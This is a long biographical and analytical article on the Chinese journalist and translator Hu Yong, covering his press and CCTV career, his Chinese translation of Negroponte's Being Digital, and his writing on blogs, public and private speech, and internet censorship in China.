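# Hu Yong: from translating Being Digital to commentary on AI

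## Career in the press, television and Peking University

Hu Yong (胡泳) is a Chinese journalist and translator who teaches at Peking University's School of Journalism and Communication. He has written about the internet since the mid-1990s, when few people in China had used it, and he now lists the social impacts of artificial intelligence among his research interests. According to Salzburg Global, a non-profit that runs international seminars, he has a bachelor's degree in English literature from Shanghai International Studies University, a master's in journalism from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a doctorate in political science from Renmin University in Beijing.

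People in China probably read Hu Yong, a journalism professor, on AI because they were already reading him on the internet. Many first knew him as the translator of *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte's 1995 book on life with digital technology, and he went on to write columns and a blog. In November 2015 ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society in New York, put the blog's readership at 3.5 million and his microblog following at 800,000. By February 2018 Thinkers50 (2018), a business that ranks management thinkers, put the blog's readership at seven million. Neither organisation explained whether a "reader" was a person or a page view, so the figures suggest a large audience but are not a reliable measure of its size.

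China has had a permanent connection to the internet since April 1994. In *博客在中國* ("Blogs in China"), Hu (2005) described the first decade as rapid growth between 1998 and 2000, followed by a crash, some quiet years, and a new round of financing and share listings in 2004. According to official figures he cited, 103 million people in China were online on 30 June 2005, 53 million of them on broadband. Only the United States had more of either. India had a similar population, an elected government and a free press, but only 24 million users. Hu attributed the difference to the Chinese state's spending of $138 billion on telecommunications networks in five years. The state had also issued more than sixty laws and regulations since 1994 to control what people published online. Hu complained that Western commentators noticed these controls but overlooked the building of the networks.

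He made the point more bluntly to the magazine Asia Week, in remarks that China Digital Times published in English. He said it was naive of some Westerners to expect foreign ideas and technology to change China quickly, and of others to think a totalitarian state had allowed no change at all. China's online population kept growing. It became the world's largest in 2008, the year Hu moved from television to the university, and had reached about 1.09 billion by the end of 2024.

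### Newspapers and magazines

Most biographies of Hu share their wording. The World Economic Forum, the Swiss publisher Chronos Verlag, ChinaFile and Thinkers50 all use the same sentence, which calls his 1997 book *Internet: The King Who Rules* "the first book introducing the Internet to Chinese readers". Hu or his university almost certainly supplied the text, so its repetition adds no evidence. Bylines and pages from the time are a better guide to dates.

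According to China Media Project (2005), Hu began his career at *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper, then moved to *Lifeweek*, a newsmagazine. He had been a reporter for eight years when he joined the editorial board of *China Internet Weekly* in 1999, so he started in about 1991. This biography, dated July 2005, is the earliest useful one, and it comes from a research programme that once hosted Hu as a fellow at the University of Hong Kong.

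Peking University's current faculty profile describes Hu as a founding member of *Lifeweek* and dates his time at the magazine from 1995 to 2000. He was a senior writer and columnist there, and his long-running column, also called "Being Digital", became the 1997 book. The two accounts differ by a year on when he left, but both may be right, since a columnist can join one magazine's board and keep writing for another.

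From 1999 to 2001 Hu was also president of the China Internet Institute, which China Media Project described as a leading think tank for internet research and consulting. He wrote columns for the web portals Sina and Tom.com and contributed to business magazines, including the Chinese edition of *Fortune*. During the boom and the crash, he therefore worked in the trade press and consulting business of the industry he was explaining to the public, which is relevant context for his early optimism. The standard biography adds that he was nominated in 2000 for a list of China's top internet industry figures, but it does not name who compiled the list.

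### China Central Television and *Win in China*

Hu was a producer at China Central Television (CCTV), the national broadcaster, from 2002 to 2008. *The Rise of China's Media Supermarket* (2008), an article in the *International Journal of Communication*, describes CCTV as a station created to be the Communist Party's mouthpiece. Hu worked on CCTV's second channel, which covered business. According to Peking University, he led the production of the programmes *Economic News*, *Dialogue* and *We*.

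It also lists him as editor-in-chief, in 2005 and 2006, of *Win in China* (赢在中国), a contest in which entrepreneurs competed for money to start a company. When CCTV launched the show in March 2006, China Daily (2006) reported that it was believed to be based on *The Apprentice*, the American programme in which Donald Trump dismissed a contestant each week. The contest was planned to last eight months. Organisers would shortlist 3,000 people, bring about 110 to Beijing and cut them to twelve. One would then leave in each episode until five remained. The winner would run a new company with registered capital of at least 10 million yuan, then about $1.2 million. The runner-up's company would have 7 million yuan and the other three 5 million each. Viewers would choose two of the twelve semi-finalists by text message, and the audience alone would pick the winner.

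The show received 120,000 applications for 108 places, according to Asia Society's *Win in China* (2009), a report on a documentary about the contest. The report lists Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, among the judges. Peking University puts the core weekly audience at about 20 million and the extended audience, which includes rebroadcasts, online viewing and DVDs, at nearly 200 million, but cites no ratings firm for either figure. By comparison, China Daily credited the singing contest *Super Girl* with more than 400 million viewers in 2005.

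Independent reporting supports the claim that the programme was popular. The Los Angeles Times' *Increasing inequities at work* (2006) called the programme a "smash-hit" and identified Wang Lifen, its executive producer, as its creator. China Daily also quoted Wang. Neither newspaper mentioned Hu, so the source for his title is the university's profile. It is safest to say that he held a senior editorial job on a programme that Wang devised.

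Hu (2009) opened *博客的私人性與公共性* ("The private and public character of blogs") with an episode from behind the scenes of the programme. In August 2006 a shortlisted contestant named Tan Mansheng, down to his last nine yuan, posted what he said might be his final blog entry on the programme's website and then disappeared. The production team, local media and web users searched for more than sixty hours before he posted again, safe. Tan told a newspaper that he had written the entry only for himself. Hu used the case as an example of a person writing privately in a place where anyone could read it, and did not mention his own connection with the programme.

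### Peking University

Hu prepared for the move to academia while still working in television. A note to his December 2005 article describes him as a doctoral student in the politics department of Renmin University's School of International Studies. According to Peking University, he joined its faculty in 2008, which is consistent with the byline of his April 2009 article, where he is listed as an associate professor.

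His promotion to full professor is harder to date. Nieman Reports, the magazine of Harvard's journalism foundation, listed him as an associate professor on a contribution dated 30 January 2014, and ChinaFile called him a professor in a biography last updated on 27 November 2015. If both were current, he was promoted between those dates. An Asia Society interview called him "a professor" in 2011, but Americans use the word for every rank. Salzburg Global's page could also mislead, because it still lists him as an associate professor although it is marked as updated in June 2026.

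He teaches New Media & Society, Internet and Politics, Internet Innovation, and Internet of Meanings. He also teaches Global Television and Modern Independent Documentaries in China, which are closer to his earlier work in television. His stated research interests include internet governance, the digital economy, contemporary Chinese documentary film and AI, which is listed last.

Much of his academic life has taken place abroad or in Hong Kong. Besides the Hong Kong fellowship that supported his 2005 article on blogs, Peking University lists visiting posts at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, UC Berkeley, UC Riverside and Waseda in Tokyo, and guest professorships at Lund and Vienna. Only his stay at the Asia Society in New York is described in detail by an independent source. Jakes (2011) interviewed him for *Hu Yong Looks Back on the Year in Chinese Media* after he had been there about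 four months. He had arrived just before the Occupy Wall Street protests and went to watch their open assemblies. The protesters' lack of leaders interested him because, he told her, the authorities in China would quickly crush a movement built around one person.

Hu also co-founded Chinavalue.net, a business website, and the Digital Forum of China, a non-profit that promotes public awareness of digitisation and "advocates a free and responsible Internet". He sat on the World Economic Forum's council on social media from 2013 to 2016, belongs to the steering committee of the Chinese Internet Research Conference, and directs an institute for information society studies under the China Information Economics Society.

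Hu's second line of work concerns management. He and the business writer Hao Yazhou wrote *Haier Purpose*, about the Chinese appliance maker Haier and Zhang Ruimin, who took over a loss-making refrigerator factory in 1984 and built it into a multinational. *The Inside Story of the Rise of Haier, China's First Super-Company*, from Thinkers50, shows close ties between Thinkers50, Zhang and Hu. Thinkers50 gave Zhang an award in 2015 and later published *Haier Purpose*, for which Zhang wrote the foreword. It nominated Hu for its Digital Thinking Award in 2017 and put him on its 2018 "Radar" list of thirty emerging management thinkers. These honours show Hu's standing with one business publisher but are weak evidence of wider recognition.

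The word "pioneer" also needs care. While Hu was still at CCTV, Asia Week reported that people on the mainland called him an "Internet pioneer", a description that at least came from others. His own blog describes him as one of the most influential "enlighteners" (启蒙者) of China's early internet. His university goes further and credits him with originating several concepts, including "Being Digital", although that was the title of Negroponte's book. A column in the 1990s and a book in 1997 do make him an early figure, but these biographies give no evidence for their claims about his influence on the internet's development in China.

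### What he could say, and where

Hu criticised CCTV and other mainstream media in 2005, when he was a CCTV producer. That June, a flood killed more than a hundred pupils at a primary school in Shalan, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. In his article on blogs that December, Hu wrote that officials had restricted the reporting, and that CCTV and other mainstream media had first kept silent and then deliberately played the story down. The article appeared in *Twenty-First Century*, a Hong Kong journal, with an author note that described him as a doctoral student and translator and did not mention CCTV.

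Universities had limits of their own. In March 2007 Zhang Ming, head of the Renmin politics department where Hu had been a student, accused the university on his blog of behaving like a government office. Within days Zhang lost the post. Hu described the affair in his 2009 article as an example of people making an institution's internal quarrels public.

That May the blogger Isaac Mao interviewed him on Twitter and asked whether professors had to censor themselves in class. Global Voices' *Isaac Mao Twinterviews Hu Yong* (2009) has the exchange in translation. Hu replied that professors faced the same limit as the media, and that people found it by testing it. He compared the limit to the American joke about obscenity, which nobody can define but everybody recognises. He opposed a boycott of news and propaganda programmes on CCTV, his former employer, because "every inch of territory is worth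 fighting for".

Peking University evidently gave Hu some room to criticize the government. In *Interview with Hu Yong* (2010), published on the university's English-language news site, he said that China had "the most rigorous censorship regime in the world" and that the government was not a neutral party in disputes between internet companies and users. The remark did not end his career, and he later became a full professor. But an English page has a different readership from a Chinese newspaper, so the interview doesn't show that he could have said the same on the evening news.

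Between 2011 and 2016, Hu wrote regularly for ChinaFile on subjects including a forced abortion in Shaanxi, new rules for messaging services and the release of the human rights lawyer Pu Zhiqiang, which he refused to call a victory. In a 2014 essay for Nieman Reports' *The State of Journalism in China*, he argued that under Xi Jinping the press was losing the ground it had gained a decade earlier. China Media Project's *The Silenced Profession* (2026) describes how news censorship then grew over ten years into a comprehensive system that reaches down to local level, with reporters now also contending with self-censorship. The latest piece on ChinaFile's list of Hu's work dates from February 2016. Tighter control or a change in what he wanted to write about might explain why the list ends there.

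## Translating Being Digital and introducing the internet to Chinese readers

Hu was writing for *Lifeweek* when he translated *Being Digital*. Negroponte, who co-founded the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had assembled the book from his essays for the technology magazine *Wired*. In Corporate Board Member's *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, he recalled that MIT's president had been amazed at how little in the book was new. Negroponte thought this was fair, since he had mostly described the place where he worked. Few people in China had seen anything like what he described. According to an official history, *The foundation-laying stage* (2018), the country had 620,000 internet users at the end of 1997, or about one person in two thousand.

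### Bits, atoms and the "Daily Me"

The book rests on a distinction between atoms and bits. Atoms make up physical things, which have weight and need storing and shipping. A bit is the smallest unit of digital information, a one or a zero. It weighs nothing, costs almost nothing to copy and can cross the world in a moment. Negroponte illustrated the difference with a story about visiting an American chip maker, where a receptionist asked him what his laptop was worth. He said between one and two million dollars, because he was counting what he had stored on it, but she wrote down $2,000 for the machine itself.

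Negroponte illustrated this with the newspaper, in a passage on page 56 of the book that Elon University includes in its database of 1990s predictions about the internet. By 1995 a newspaper was already digital from conception to layout. The bits became atoms only at the last step, when a press put ink on paper. Negroponte asked readers to imagine leaving that step out. The publisher would send the bits to the reader, who could print them at home, read them on a laptop or, one day, use a thin, flexible display that looked like paper. The journalism would be the same, but nobody would need the printing plant or the lorries. The savings could be large, since he put inventory, shipping and returns at 45 per cent of the cost of textbooks.

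He concluded from such cases that an industry's future depended on how far its product could be turned into bits. Makers of cashmere sweaters had little to fear, while video rental shops would be among the first to disappear.

A newspaper made of bits can be different for each reader, and Negroponte called this personal edition the "Daily Me". In the pages that Elon University quotes, he described a paper that mixed the headlines with news of the reader's acquaintances, the people they would meet tomorrow and the places they were about to visit. He thought a reader might pay the *Boston Globe* more for ten well-chosen pages than for a hundred. On a Sunday afternoon, they might prefer the "Daily Us", with a crossword and stories on subjects they had never thought to look for. A knob on the screen, like a volume control, would turn personalisation up or down, and a slider would move the political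 slant from left to right. He expected software to sort stories by their labels at first and, in what he called the distant future, to read each one in full, as language models now do.

In this design, readers control what they see, whereas on most later platforms recommendation algorithms choose for them, using data on their past behaviour. The later worry about information cocoons, in which people see only what they already like, is largely about this shift of control from readers to software.

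Negroponte's larger claims come in the epilogue, which Elon University also excerpts. He expected digital life to have four effects:

- **Decentralising:** centralist views of how to organise life would become a thing of the past.
- **Globalising:** the nation-state would change greatly, and within fifty years governments would be both larger and smaller.
- **Harmonising:** children who could make friends anywhere would grow up without many of the old prejudices, and rival disciplines and businesses would start to collaborate.
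- **Empowering:** people would have more access to information, more mobility and more ability to change things. He said his optimism came from this effect above all.

He did concede that bits cannot feed the hungry and that computers cannot settle moral questions.

The four qualities do not follow equally well from the difference between bits and atoms. If anyone can send information cheaply, people depend less on a central distributor, so there is at least an argument for decentralisation. Harmony needs a further assumption, that people who can reach one another will get on. Negroponte offered little support for this assumption beyond his impression of the young and of colleagues who had begun to work together. *Life Is About More Than 'Being Digital'*, an early review in The Christian Science Monitor, praised the book's clarity but made a related complaint, that it showed no appreciation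 of what separates people from the machines that process their information.

### The Chinese edition and its title

Hu translated *Being Digital* with Fan Haiyan (范海燕) for Hainan Publishing House. Chinese scholars cite the edition as either 1996 or 1997. Douban, China's main site for readers' reviews, lists it as 1997, which fits the release of the twentieth-anniversary edition in 2017. A Taiwanese publisher had already brought out its own Chinese translation in 1995.

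The book sold well, though exact sales are hard to establish. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, called the translation a best seller at the time but gave no figure. On Douban, 1,728 people have marked the Hainan edition as read and 782 the 2017 edition, compared with 46 for the original American hardback. The site opened only in 2005, so these counts don't measure the book's early readership. They suggest that Chinese readers overwhelmingly read Negroponte in translation, and that some were still doing so decades later. Not all of them shared his optimism, and one reviewer used the heading "The author sings its praises, but I am worried".

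The Taiwanese edition was titled 數位革命, "Digital Revolution". Hu and Fan's title, 数字化生存, is stranger and has lasted better. 数字化 means "digitised", and its last character marks a process, as "-ise" does in English. 生存 means "existence", but it is also the ordinary word for "survival". A translator who wanted "being" in the philosophical sense would have used 存在.

The Chinese title, 数字化生存, can only describe how living things get by, whereas "being digital" could apply to a newspaper as easily as to a person. The Chinese also carries a hint of pressure that the English lacks, because a reader can take it to mean that people will have to become digital to survive. The hint has some basis in the book, since Negroponte wrote that nobody could stop the digital age, but his tone was cheerful and the Chinese phrase is at best neutral. That may have helped it become a common expression, since people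 who are anxious about technology can use it as easily as people who are excited.

Peking University's claim that Hu originated "Being Digital" is therefore partly right about the words, though not about the ideas, since he and Fan together produced a Chinese phrase with a meaning of its own. According to the biography on his blog, Hu also runs a public account called "beingdigital" on the messaging service WeChat.

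### Who read it, and whether it moved the founders

Chinese readers were partly prepared for the book. Liu (2019), in *Information Fantasies*, traces how ideas about an "information society" spread in China from the 1980s, helped by a translation of *The Third Wave* by the American futurist Alvin Toffler and by Toffler's visits in 1983 and 1988. By 1993 the word "information" had spread to practitioners of qigong, a traditional system of breathing and movement, who gathered outside Beijing that year wearing cooking pots they called "information pots". Internet access was already on sale in the capital. *网络时代的中国* ("China in the Internet Age"), a history in English, describes a billboard by Yinghaiwei, the country's first private internet provider, with a question about how far the Chinese people were from the information superhighway. The answer given was 1,500 metres to the north, where the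 company had its centre.

The government was also interested, and in February 1997 an office of the State Council, China's cabinet, held a seminar on the "digital information revolution". China Daily's *The foundation laying stage*, a copy of the same official history, treats the seminar as the start of China's "Internet enlightenment". The translation therefore appeared around the time officials were looking for a way to talk about its subject. That helps explain its success, but it also makes it harder to measure how much influence the translation had on its own.

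The best-known evidence of that influence comes from Negroponte's visit to Beijing in the late 1990s. South China Morning Post's *Pop star welcome guru behind digital hurricane* describes a host working the audience as if at a concert. Charles Zhang (张朝阳), chief executive of the search company Sohu, called Negroponte a genius and a prophet, and said his book was the key with which Chinese people could understand the digital world. "We have a Negroponte complex," he said. InternetNews' *In China, Net Guru Praises "Disrespect for Authority"* reports that Negroponte spent three days meeting officials, entrepreneurs and researchers, and that Chinese television and newspapers profiled him. He told his audience that a digital society would need some disrespect for authority.

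Zhang was not a neutral witness, however. Sohu hosted the event, and Negroponte had invested in Zhang's business. Time's *A Wily Fox Puts China Online* reports that Zhang persuaded Negroponte and colleagues to supply $225,000 in seed money, and dates this to 1997. Other accounts say the company was founded in 1996. Zhang had also been MIT's liaison officer for mainland China before he went home to start a business, according to O'Neill's profile of him in the *South China Morning Post*. He could read *Being Digital* in English and had access to its author. Negroponte clearly helped create one important Chinese internet company, but he did so as an investor, and none of this required Hu's translation.

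Showing that the Chinese text influenced founders would require a business plan, letter or interview from the 1990s in which someone who had read it explained what they did as a result. Later tributes are weaker evidence, because successful founders have good reason to recall an inspiring book, and interviewers rarely seek out readers who did nothing or whose companies failed. *中国互联网历史研究的面向与路径* ("Aspects and approaches in research on Chinese internet history") similarly criticizes Chinese internet business histories for magnifying business elites and successful companies. The translation probably shaped how educated people in China talked about the internet, but it is unclear whether it changed what anyone built.

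### The *Lifeweek* column and *Internet: The King Who Rules*

Hu also explained the internet in a book of his own, *Internet: The King Who Rules* (网络为王), which grew out of his *Lifeweek* column and was published in 1997. According to Peking University, it covers the internet's origins, development, state at the time and likely future. Negroponte could concentrate on the future in *Being Digital* because he was writing for Americans, about a third of whom had a computer at home. Chinese magazine readers in 1996 still needed to learn what the internet was and where it had come from.

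According to Hu's standard biography, the book was the first to introduce the internet to Chinese readers. The university makes the narrower claim that it was China's first comprehensive monograph on the subject.

The broad version of the claim is wrong, because other books on the subject were also on sale. Peking University Press had published a translation of *The Road Ahead*, by the Microsoft founder Bill Gates, in 1996. Gates wrote more about a future "information highway" than about the internet of the time, but a Chinese reader would certainly have learned from him that computers were about to connect everyone. Hu and Fan's translation of *Being Digital* appeared at about the same time as *The King Who Rules*, and it can also fairly be said to have introduced Chinese readers to the internet.

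The narrower version is plausible. Both rival books are translations of American works, and neither is a history or survey of the internet, so Hu may well have been the first mainland author to write a general book about it. Confirming this would require checking Chinese publishers' lists from 1995 to 1997. The evidence supports only calling him "one of the first Chinese authors to write a general book about the internet", which is enough to make the book historically interesting.

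### Where the forecasts failed

In a preface written in 2016 for the twentieth-anniversary Chinese edition, Negroponte conceded that digitisation had not brought harmony, one of the four effects he had expected. He was more positive in an interview with Corporate Board Member published in 2025. Asked whether it surprised him how far technology had separated people, he said he didn't know that it had, and that he thought it had brought many of them closer together.

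The two statements can be reconciled, because technology can make it easier for friends to meet without improving relations between strangers or between countries. His evidence in the interview was that phones save people the trouble of arranging when and where to meet, so friends have more time for each other. The epilogue's promise of a generation with fewer prejudices and "greater world harmony" was much bigger.

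The forecast about nation-states has done no better. In a 1995 *Wired* column quoted by Elon University, Negroponte wrote that the nation-state might go away altogether. The book's milder forecast, about the shape of government in fifty years, can't be judged until 2045, but China has so far moved in the opposite direction. Negroponte missed that governments could police digital traffic as they police goods. He tells of attending a record company's retreat in Vancouver, where customs officers held up a shipment of discs while he sat in his hotel room exchanging files with MIT that no officer could stop. The Chinese government then built a system of filters, known as the Great Firewall, to control such traffic at its border.

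Hu saw this as early as 2009. In a Twitter interview that Global Voices translated, Isaac Mao suggested that *Being Digital* had been too idealistic. Hu admitted that he had once been as optimistic as Negroponte, but he defended the book's central point. He argued that society's basic material was becoming bits, which explained both why so many industries were in trouble and why the Chinese government spent so much on its internet firewall. This is a fair defence of the book's diagnosis but not of its epilogue, because a state that understands the importance of bits can use that knowledge to control them.

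Negroponte was also too hopeful that people could do without large companies. In a passage that Elon University has logged, he argued that distributing atoms takes an enormous firm, but in principle nobody needs one to move bits. He would happily pay the technology reporter John Markoff two cents a story and do without the newspaper. Part of this came true, and many writers now sell subscriptions directly to their readers. But Negroponte also mentioned that he would never have heard of Markoff without *The New York Times*. Getting strangers to notice a story remained difficult even as sending one became nearly free. The companies that control what people notice, such as Google in the United States and Tencent and ByteDance in China, grew larger than most of the distributors they displaced.

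Negroponte underestimated the growth of the Chinese internet. In Beijing, he predicted 10 million users by the end of 2000, InternetNews reported, but the official count reached 22.5 million. He also expected the internet to grow more slowly in Asia than in other regions, partly because East Asian languages use characters instead of Roman letters, according to the South China Morning Post. He thought China would overcome this because Chinese parents would buy computers for their children's education.

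### Later translations

Peking University lists four more translations by Hu, all of books by Americans. Two are by Clay Shirky, who teaches at New York University. In *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), Shirky argued that people used to need an organisation, with managers and a payroll, to do anything large together, but that the internet had made coordination so easy that loose groups could now manage without one. Hu's edition has another freely translated title, 未来是湿的 ("The Future Is Wet"), in which "wet" stands for warm and informal human ties. *Cognitive Surplus* (2010) is about the free time such groups can draw on. Shirky estimated that all of Wikipedia represented about 100 million hours of human thought, while Americans spent some 200 billion hours a year watching television. He argued that moving even a small part of that time to making things together would have enormous results.

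David Weinberger's *Too Big to Know* (2012) applies Negroponte's argument about newspapers to knowledge. Books and journals have limited room, so for centuries editors and experts had to decide what to leave out, and people came to think of knowledge as the settled body of statements that remained. A network has no such limit and can hold every claim along with every objection to it, so knowledge becomes too large and unsettled for any expert to master.

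The fourth author is Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist whose *Technologies of Freedom* came out in 1983, twelve years before *Being Digital*. Pool started from American law, which treated three kinds of communication differently. Print had strong protection from government control, telephone companies had to carry everyone's messages, and broadcasters needed a licence. Pool saw that all three would merge into one electronic system and feared that governments would extend the tighter broadcasting rules to all of it, including what had once been print.

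These books all consider what happens to institutions when communication becomes cheap, and whether individuals gain what the institutions lose. Shirky mostly expected that they would, and Weinberger was hopeful but had more reservations. Pool thought that electronic media could support freedom, but that law and policy would decide whether they did. Negroponte's epilogue doesn't allow for that condition, because he treated the digital age as a force of nature. Pool's view best fits what happened in China.

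## The Rising Cacophony and its argument about public and private speech

Hu's best-known academic book, *The Rising Cacophony*, was first published in 2008 with the subtitle "Personal Expression and Public Discussion in the Internet Age". The book is about how the two are connected. People write online for their own reasons, strangers read what they write, and the result is something like a public debate, although few of the writers meant to start one.

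The Chinese title, 众声喧哗, means roughly "many voices clamouring". Literary scholars also use the phrase to translate "heteroglossia", a term associated with the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who argued that a novel draws its material from the different ways social groups speak. *Heteroglossia, Hypertext* quotes his phrase "a multiplicity of social voices". Hu may well have had Bakhtin in mind, but he explained the title differently in the 2009 Twitter interview that Global Voices translated. He said the Chinese had once been completely silent, so when they first had a chance to speak, nobody spoke properly and everyone just made noise. He still valued the noise as treatment for the wound left by a thousand years of autocracy.

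For Hu, the many voices are closer to a stage of recovery than to the permanent richness Bakhtin saw in them. Li Yonggang (2009), a political scientist at Nanjing University, took the phrase in a more Bakhtinian way in *中國互聯網上的民意表達* ("The expression of public opinion on China's internet"), which cited Hu's book and contrasted its "cacophony" with a "hegemonic monologue".

According to Peking University's profile of Hu, the book won the Wu Yuzhang Humanities and Social Sciences Prize, which Renmin University administers. The profile doesn't give the year or grade of the award. Global Voices (2009) drew attention to introductory remarks on the book by the Hong Kong commentator Leung Man To, which Alice Poon had translated from ifeng.com. In Poon's *Internet With Chinese Characteristics* (2009), Leung begins by saying that the internet has a status in China that it has nowhere else. Neither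 Leung's praise nor Li's citation is a scholarly review, and Li borrowed the book's title more than its reasoning.

### Blogs before the book

Hu had begun working on the subject three years earlier, partly in response to the *New York Times* columnist Nicholas Kristof. On 24 May 2005, Kristof wrote from Beijing that the Communist Party had survived the Nationalists, the American army in Korea and the Tiananmen protests, but might have met its match in the internet. He thought blogs were starting to act as a watchdog press and that the party would fail to suppress them. In reply, Hu pointed to the state's spending on networks and wrote that little makes headway in China without a strong push from the government.

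The reply improves on Kristof's picture but doesn't refute his prediction, because a government can build a network for trade and then find that it also carries criticism. Hu's conclusion was close to Kristof's. He ended the article by calling the rise of blogs a sign of a growing civil society, which would help a democratic process that China urgently needed. Unlike Kristof, he thought the party could gain from it, because more open media would give the government a dependable way to learn what people wanted. It had no such way, since officials had suppressed petitioners and forbidden most demonstrations, and fair elections were a remote prospect.

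Zhou Yongming (2009), in *互聯網與民主* ("The internet and democracy"), later described the way of thinking that Hu was objecting to. Zhou argued that Western writers had pictured the internet as a giant beast that the Chinese government would inevitably try, and fail, to tame.

Hu sorted China's bloggers into three groups. The "angry youth" (愤青) were educated young city dwellers indignant about social injustice. The press often used the term as an insult, but Hu defended it. When the authorities stopped the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Weekend* from printing its reports on the Shalan school flood, the reports soon appeared on blogs. The "petty bourgeois" (小资) were office workers who wrote about feelings and taste. The third group was commercial, mostly companies that had raised venture capital to host blogs but had not yet found a way to profit from them.

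The first blogger to become famous across China was Muzimei, who published a diary of her sex life. Hu admitted that most people went online for gossip, friends and games, and wrote that the internet satisfied both the desire to take part in politics and the desire to escape it. His own evidence therefore makes his democratic conclusion look optimistic. A 2003 survey of twelve Chinese cities gave him some support, with 60.8 per cent of internet users agreeing that the internet would give people more chances to comment on the government's work.

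### How private writing becomes public

In "The Rising Cacophony," an article from April 2009, Hu examined how one person's diary becomes a public concern, which a classification of bloggers can't explain. The article briefly sets out his argument about personal expression and public discussion.

Hu used "public" to describe both texts that anyone can read and texts whose subject concerns people other than the writer. A diary pinned to a noticeboard is public only in the first sense. Most of Hu's examples are of writing that became public in one sense before the other.

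Hu started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's view that people in company constantly manage the impression they make. Blogs change the conditions for doing this. Visitors read an old-fashioned personal homepage like a notice and then left. A blog consists of separate posts, each connected to other people's writing by comments, quotations and links, so a stranger can arrive at any entry without having met the author or read the previous entry. Bloggers know a small core of their readers and tend to imagine the rest as similar, so they write as they would to friends. Storage then preserves the entry, and search engines deliver it to people the author never intended it for. Hu followed the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin in describing the result as a loss of control, because once an act exists in digital form, it can turn up at any place and time in the future.

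Hu therefore used an unusual test of privacy, which was whether people can easily go back to being private after revealing personal things. He gave little weight to the choice to reveal them, since everyone does so in some settings.

Tan Mansheng, a contestant on *Win in China*, set off a search with a "last" blog entry written at five past midnight on 3 August 2006. He wrote it on an unfamiliar computer in an unfamiliar city, after paying ten yuan for internet time. He said he meant to spend the rest of his money on a last breakfast and did not know whether he would see the morning. The search covered Hunan, where he came from, Xinjiang, where he had worked, and Shaanxi, where he had written the post. He reappeared on the evening of 5 August with a post whose title was the word "thanks" three times.

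Meanwhile, some web users had accused Tan of staging the episode for attention. Hu accepted Tan's claim that he had been writing only for himself, and treated his surprise at the response as the important detail. Tan had thought of the page as a place to let out his feelings, but readers acted because they saw a man in danger.

Survey evidence later in the same article suggests that Tan's claim is incomplete. In a 2006 survey by the Internet Society of China, 83.5 per cent of bloggers said they wrote to record their moods, but more than 60 per cent also wanted to express their opinions. Only 17.8 per cent did not want too many people to read them, and 30 per cent watched their page views closely. People can want comfort from strangers and still want privacy from them. This ambivalence fits Hu's argument better than forgetfulness does, because it explains why bloggers kept writing this way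 after they learned who could read them.

Tan's post drew a lot of attention but little debate. Hu's best example of debate is the case of Wu Youming, a traffic policeman in Huangshi, in the central province of Hubei. In 2005 Wu's superiors docked him 803 yuan for failing to collect his quota of fines. He sent a letter of complaint through official channels, but nobody answered. On 5 January 2006 he reworked the letter into a post on the Tianya forum, under his real name, asking why traffic police were so fond of fines. The post had more than 20,000 views and 1,000 replies by the end of the day.

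Wu later said that he had written it only to defend his own dignity, and that the replies had awakened his sense of the public. He then wrote about police work in general, and *Southern Weekend* reprinted part of one post. In March 2007 the city's police bureau dismissed him. Its spokesman complained that Wu had magnified limited problems online until people thought all police behaved this way.

Wu's case shows each step of the argument. He had a private grievance, and his employer gave him no hearing. Strangers recognised their own experience in it, and their response changed what he thought he was writing about. He suffered the consequences alone.

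Li explained in more detail than Hu why one post among millions draws a thousand replies. Large forums ran software that counted clicks and replies and moved the busiest threads to the front page, where more people clicked on them. Users also copied these threads elsewhere, so they survived when censors deleted the originals. Li compared the process to voting, because a single click is negligible but the total can be decisive. He thought the biggest factor in which stories won was resentment between officials and ordinary people, between rich and poor, and between the West and China. In 2008, the portal NetEase published about 2.4 million news items and received 41.7 million comments on them, about seventeen per item.

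Hu cited a 2004 study by the linguist Susan Herring and colleagues, in which 70.4 per cent of the blogs sampled were personal diaries and only 12.6 per cent commented mainly on outside events. The average post had 0.3 comments. He concluded that observers had exaggerated the importance of blogs as news, and that blogs would complement the established media without replacing them. He expected people to keep renegotiating the line between public and private, because neither law nor custom had yet settled it.

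### Censorship, quarrels and large companies

In the same month Hu made a much bolder argument to Danwei, a website about Chinese media. In an extract published by China Digital Times, he argued that the pyramid structure of traditional computer systems gives "dictatorial power to the system operator", whereas the internet has no owner or controller. He believed that this decentralisation was spreading into society, and that centralised power would come to seem stale.

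This is the weakest argument in his work on the subject. It draws a conclusion about how people are governed from how computers are connected, without explaining why one follows from the other. Others had already tried the same argument. *管治私有化與網絡信息接收語境* (2006) ("The privatisation of governance and the context in which people receive online information") recalled that many people had once predicted Chinese controls would fail because the network had no centre or hierarchy, and described the disappointment that followed. Meng Bingchun (2009), in *解構新媒體的民主神話* ("Deconstructing the democratic myth of new media"), traced similar hopes back to early radio and warned against overrating technology's power to escape its social setting.

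Hu himself had supplied the counter-evidence, which shows that a network without a single owner can still pass through a few companies that a government can instruct. His 2005 article described filters at every level of the Chinese network, from individual applications to the backbone. After the authorities briefly closed three blog hosts in March 2004, Chinese hosts installed screening software and hired staff to delete posts. Microsoft's blogging service checked its Chinese users' posts for words such as "freedom" and "democracy". From March 2005, even personal sites had to register with the state or risk closure and a fine of 10,000 yuan.

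By the end of 2011 Hu had lowered his expectations of microblogs. He told Asia Society that the idea that they would transform Chinese politics was "only a fantasy". Microblogs did bring news to light, he told Jakes, and after that year's high-speed train crash officials lost their posts and victims' families received compensation. But the State Council had still not published the full report it had promised.

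That judgement has held up better than the one he gave Danwei, though his earlier hope was partly justified. Esarey and Xiao (2011), in *Digital Communication and Political Change in China*, compared the content of newspapers and blogs and found that digital media had made public discourse considerably freer. The state did not become freer as a result. China Books Review's *Yi-Ling Liu on the Changing Chinese Web* (2026) recalls Bill Clinton's joke in 2000 that controlling the internet would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall, and observes that Beijing has since done it, with varying success. Liu's book *The Wall Dancers*, which The Nation (2026) reviewed, describes the relationship between state and society as a dance in which each side adjusts to the other. Li had described the government's side of this adjustment in 2009, when he attributed its concessions to online opinion to opportunism.

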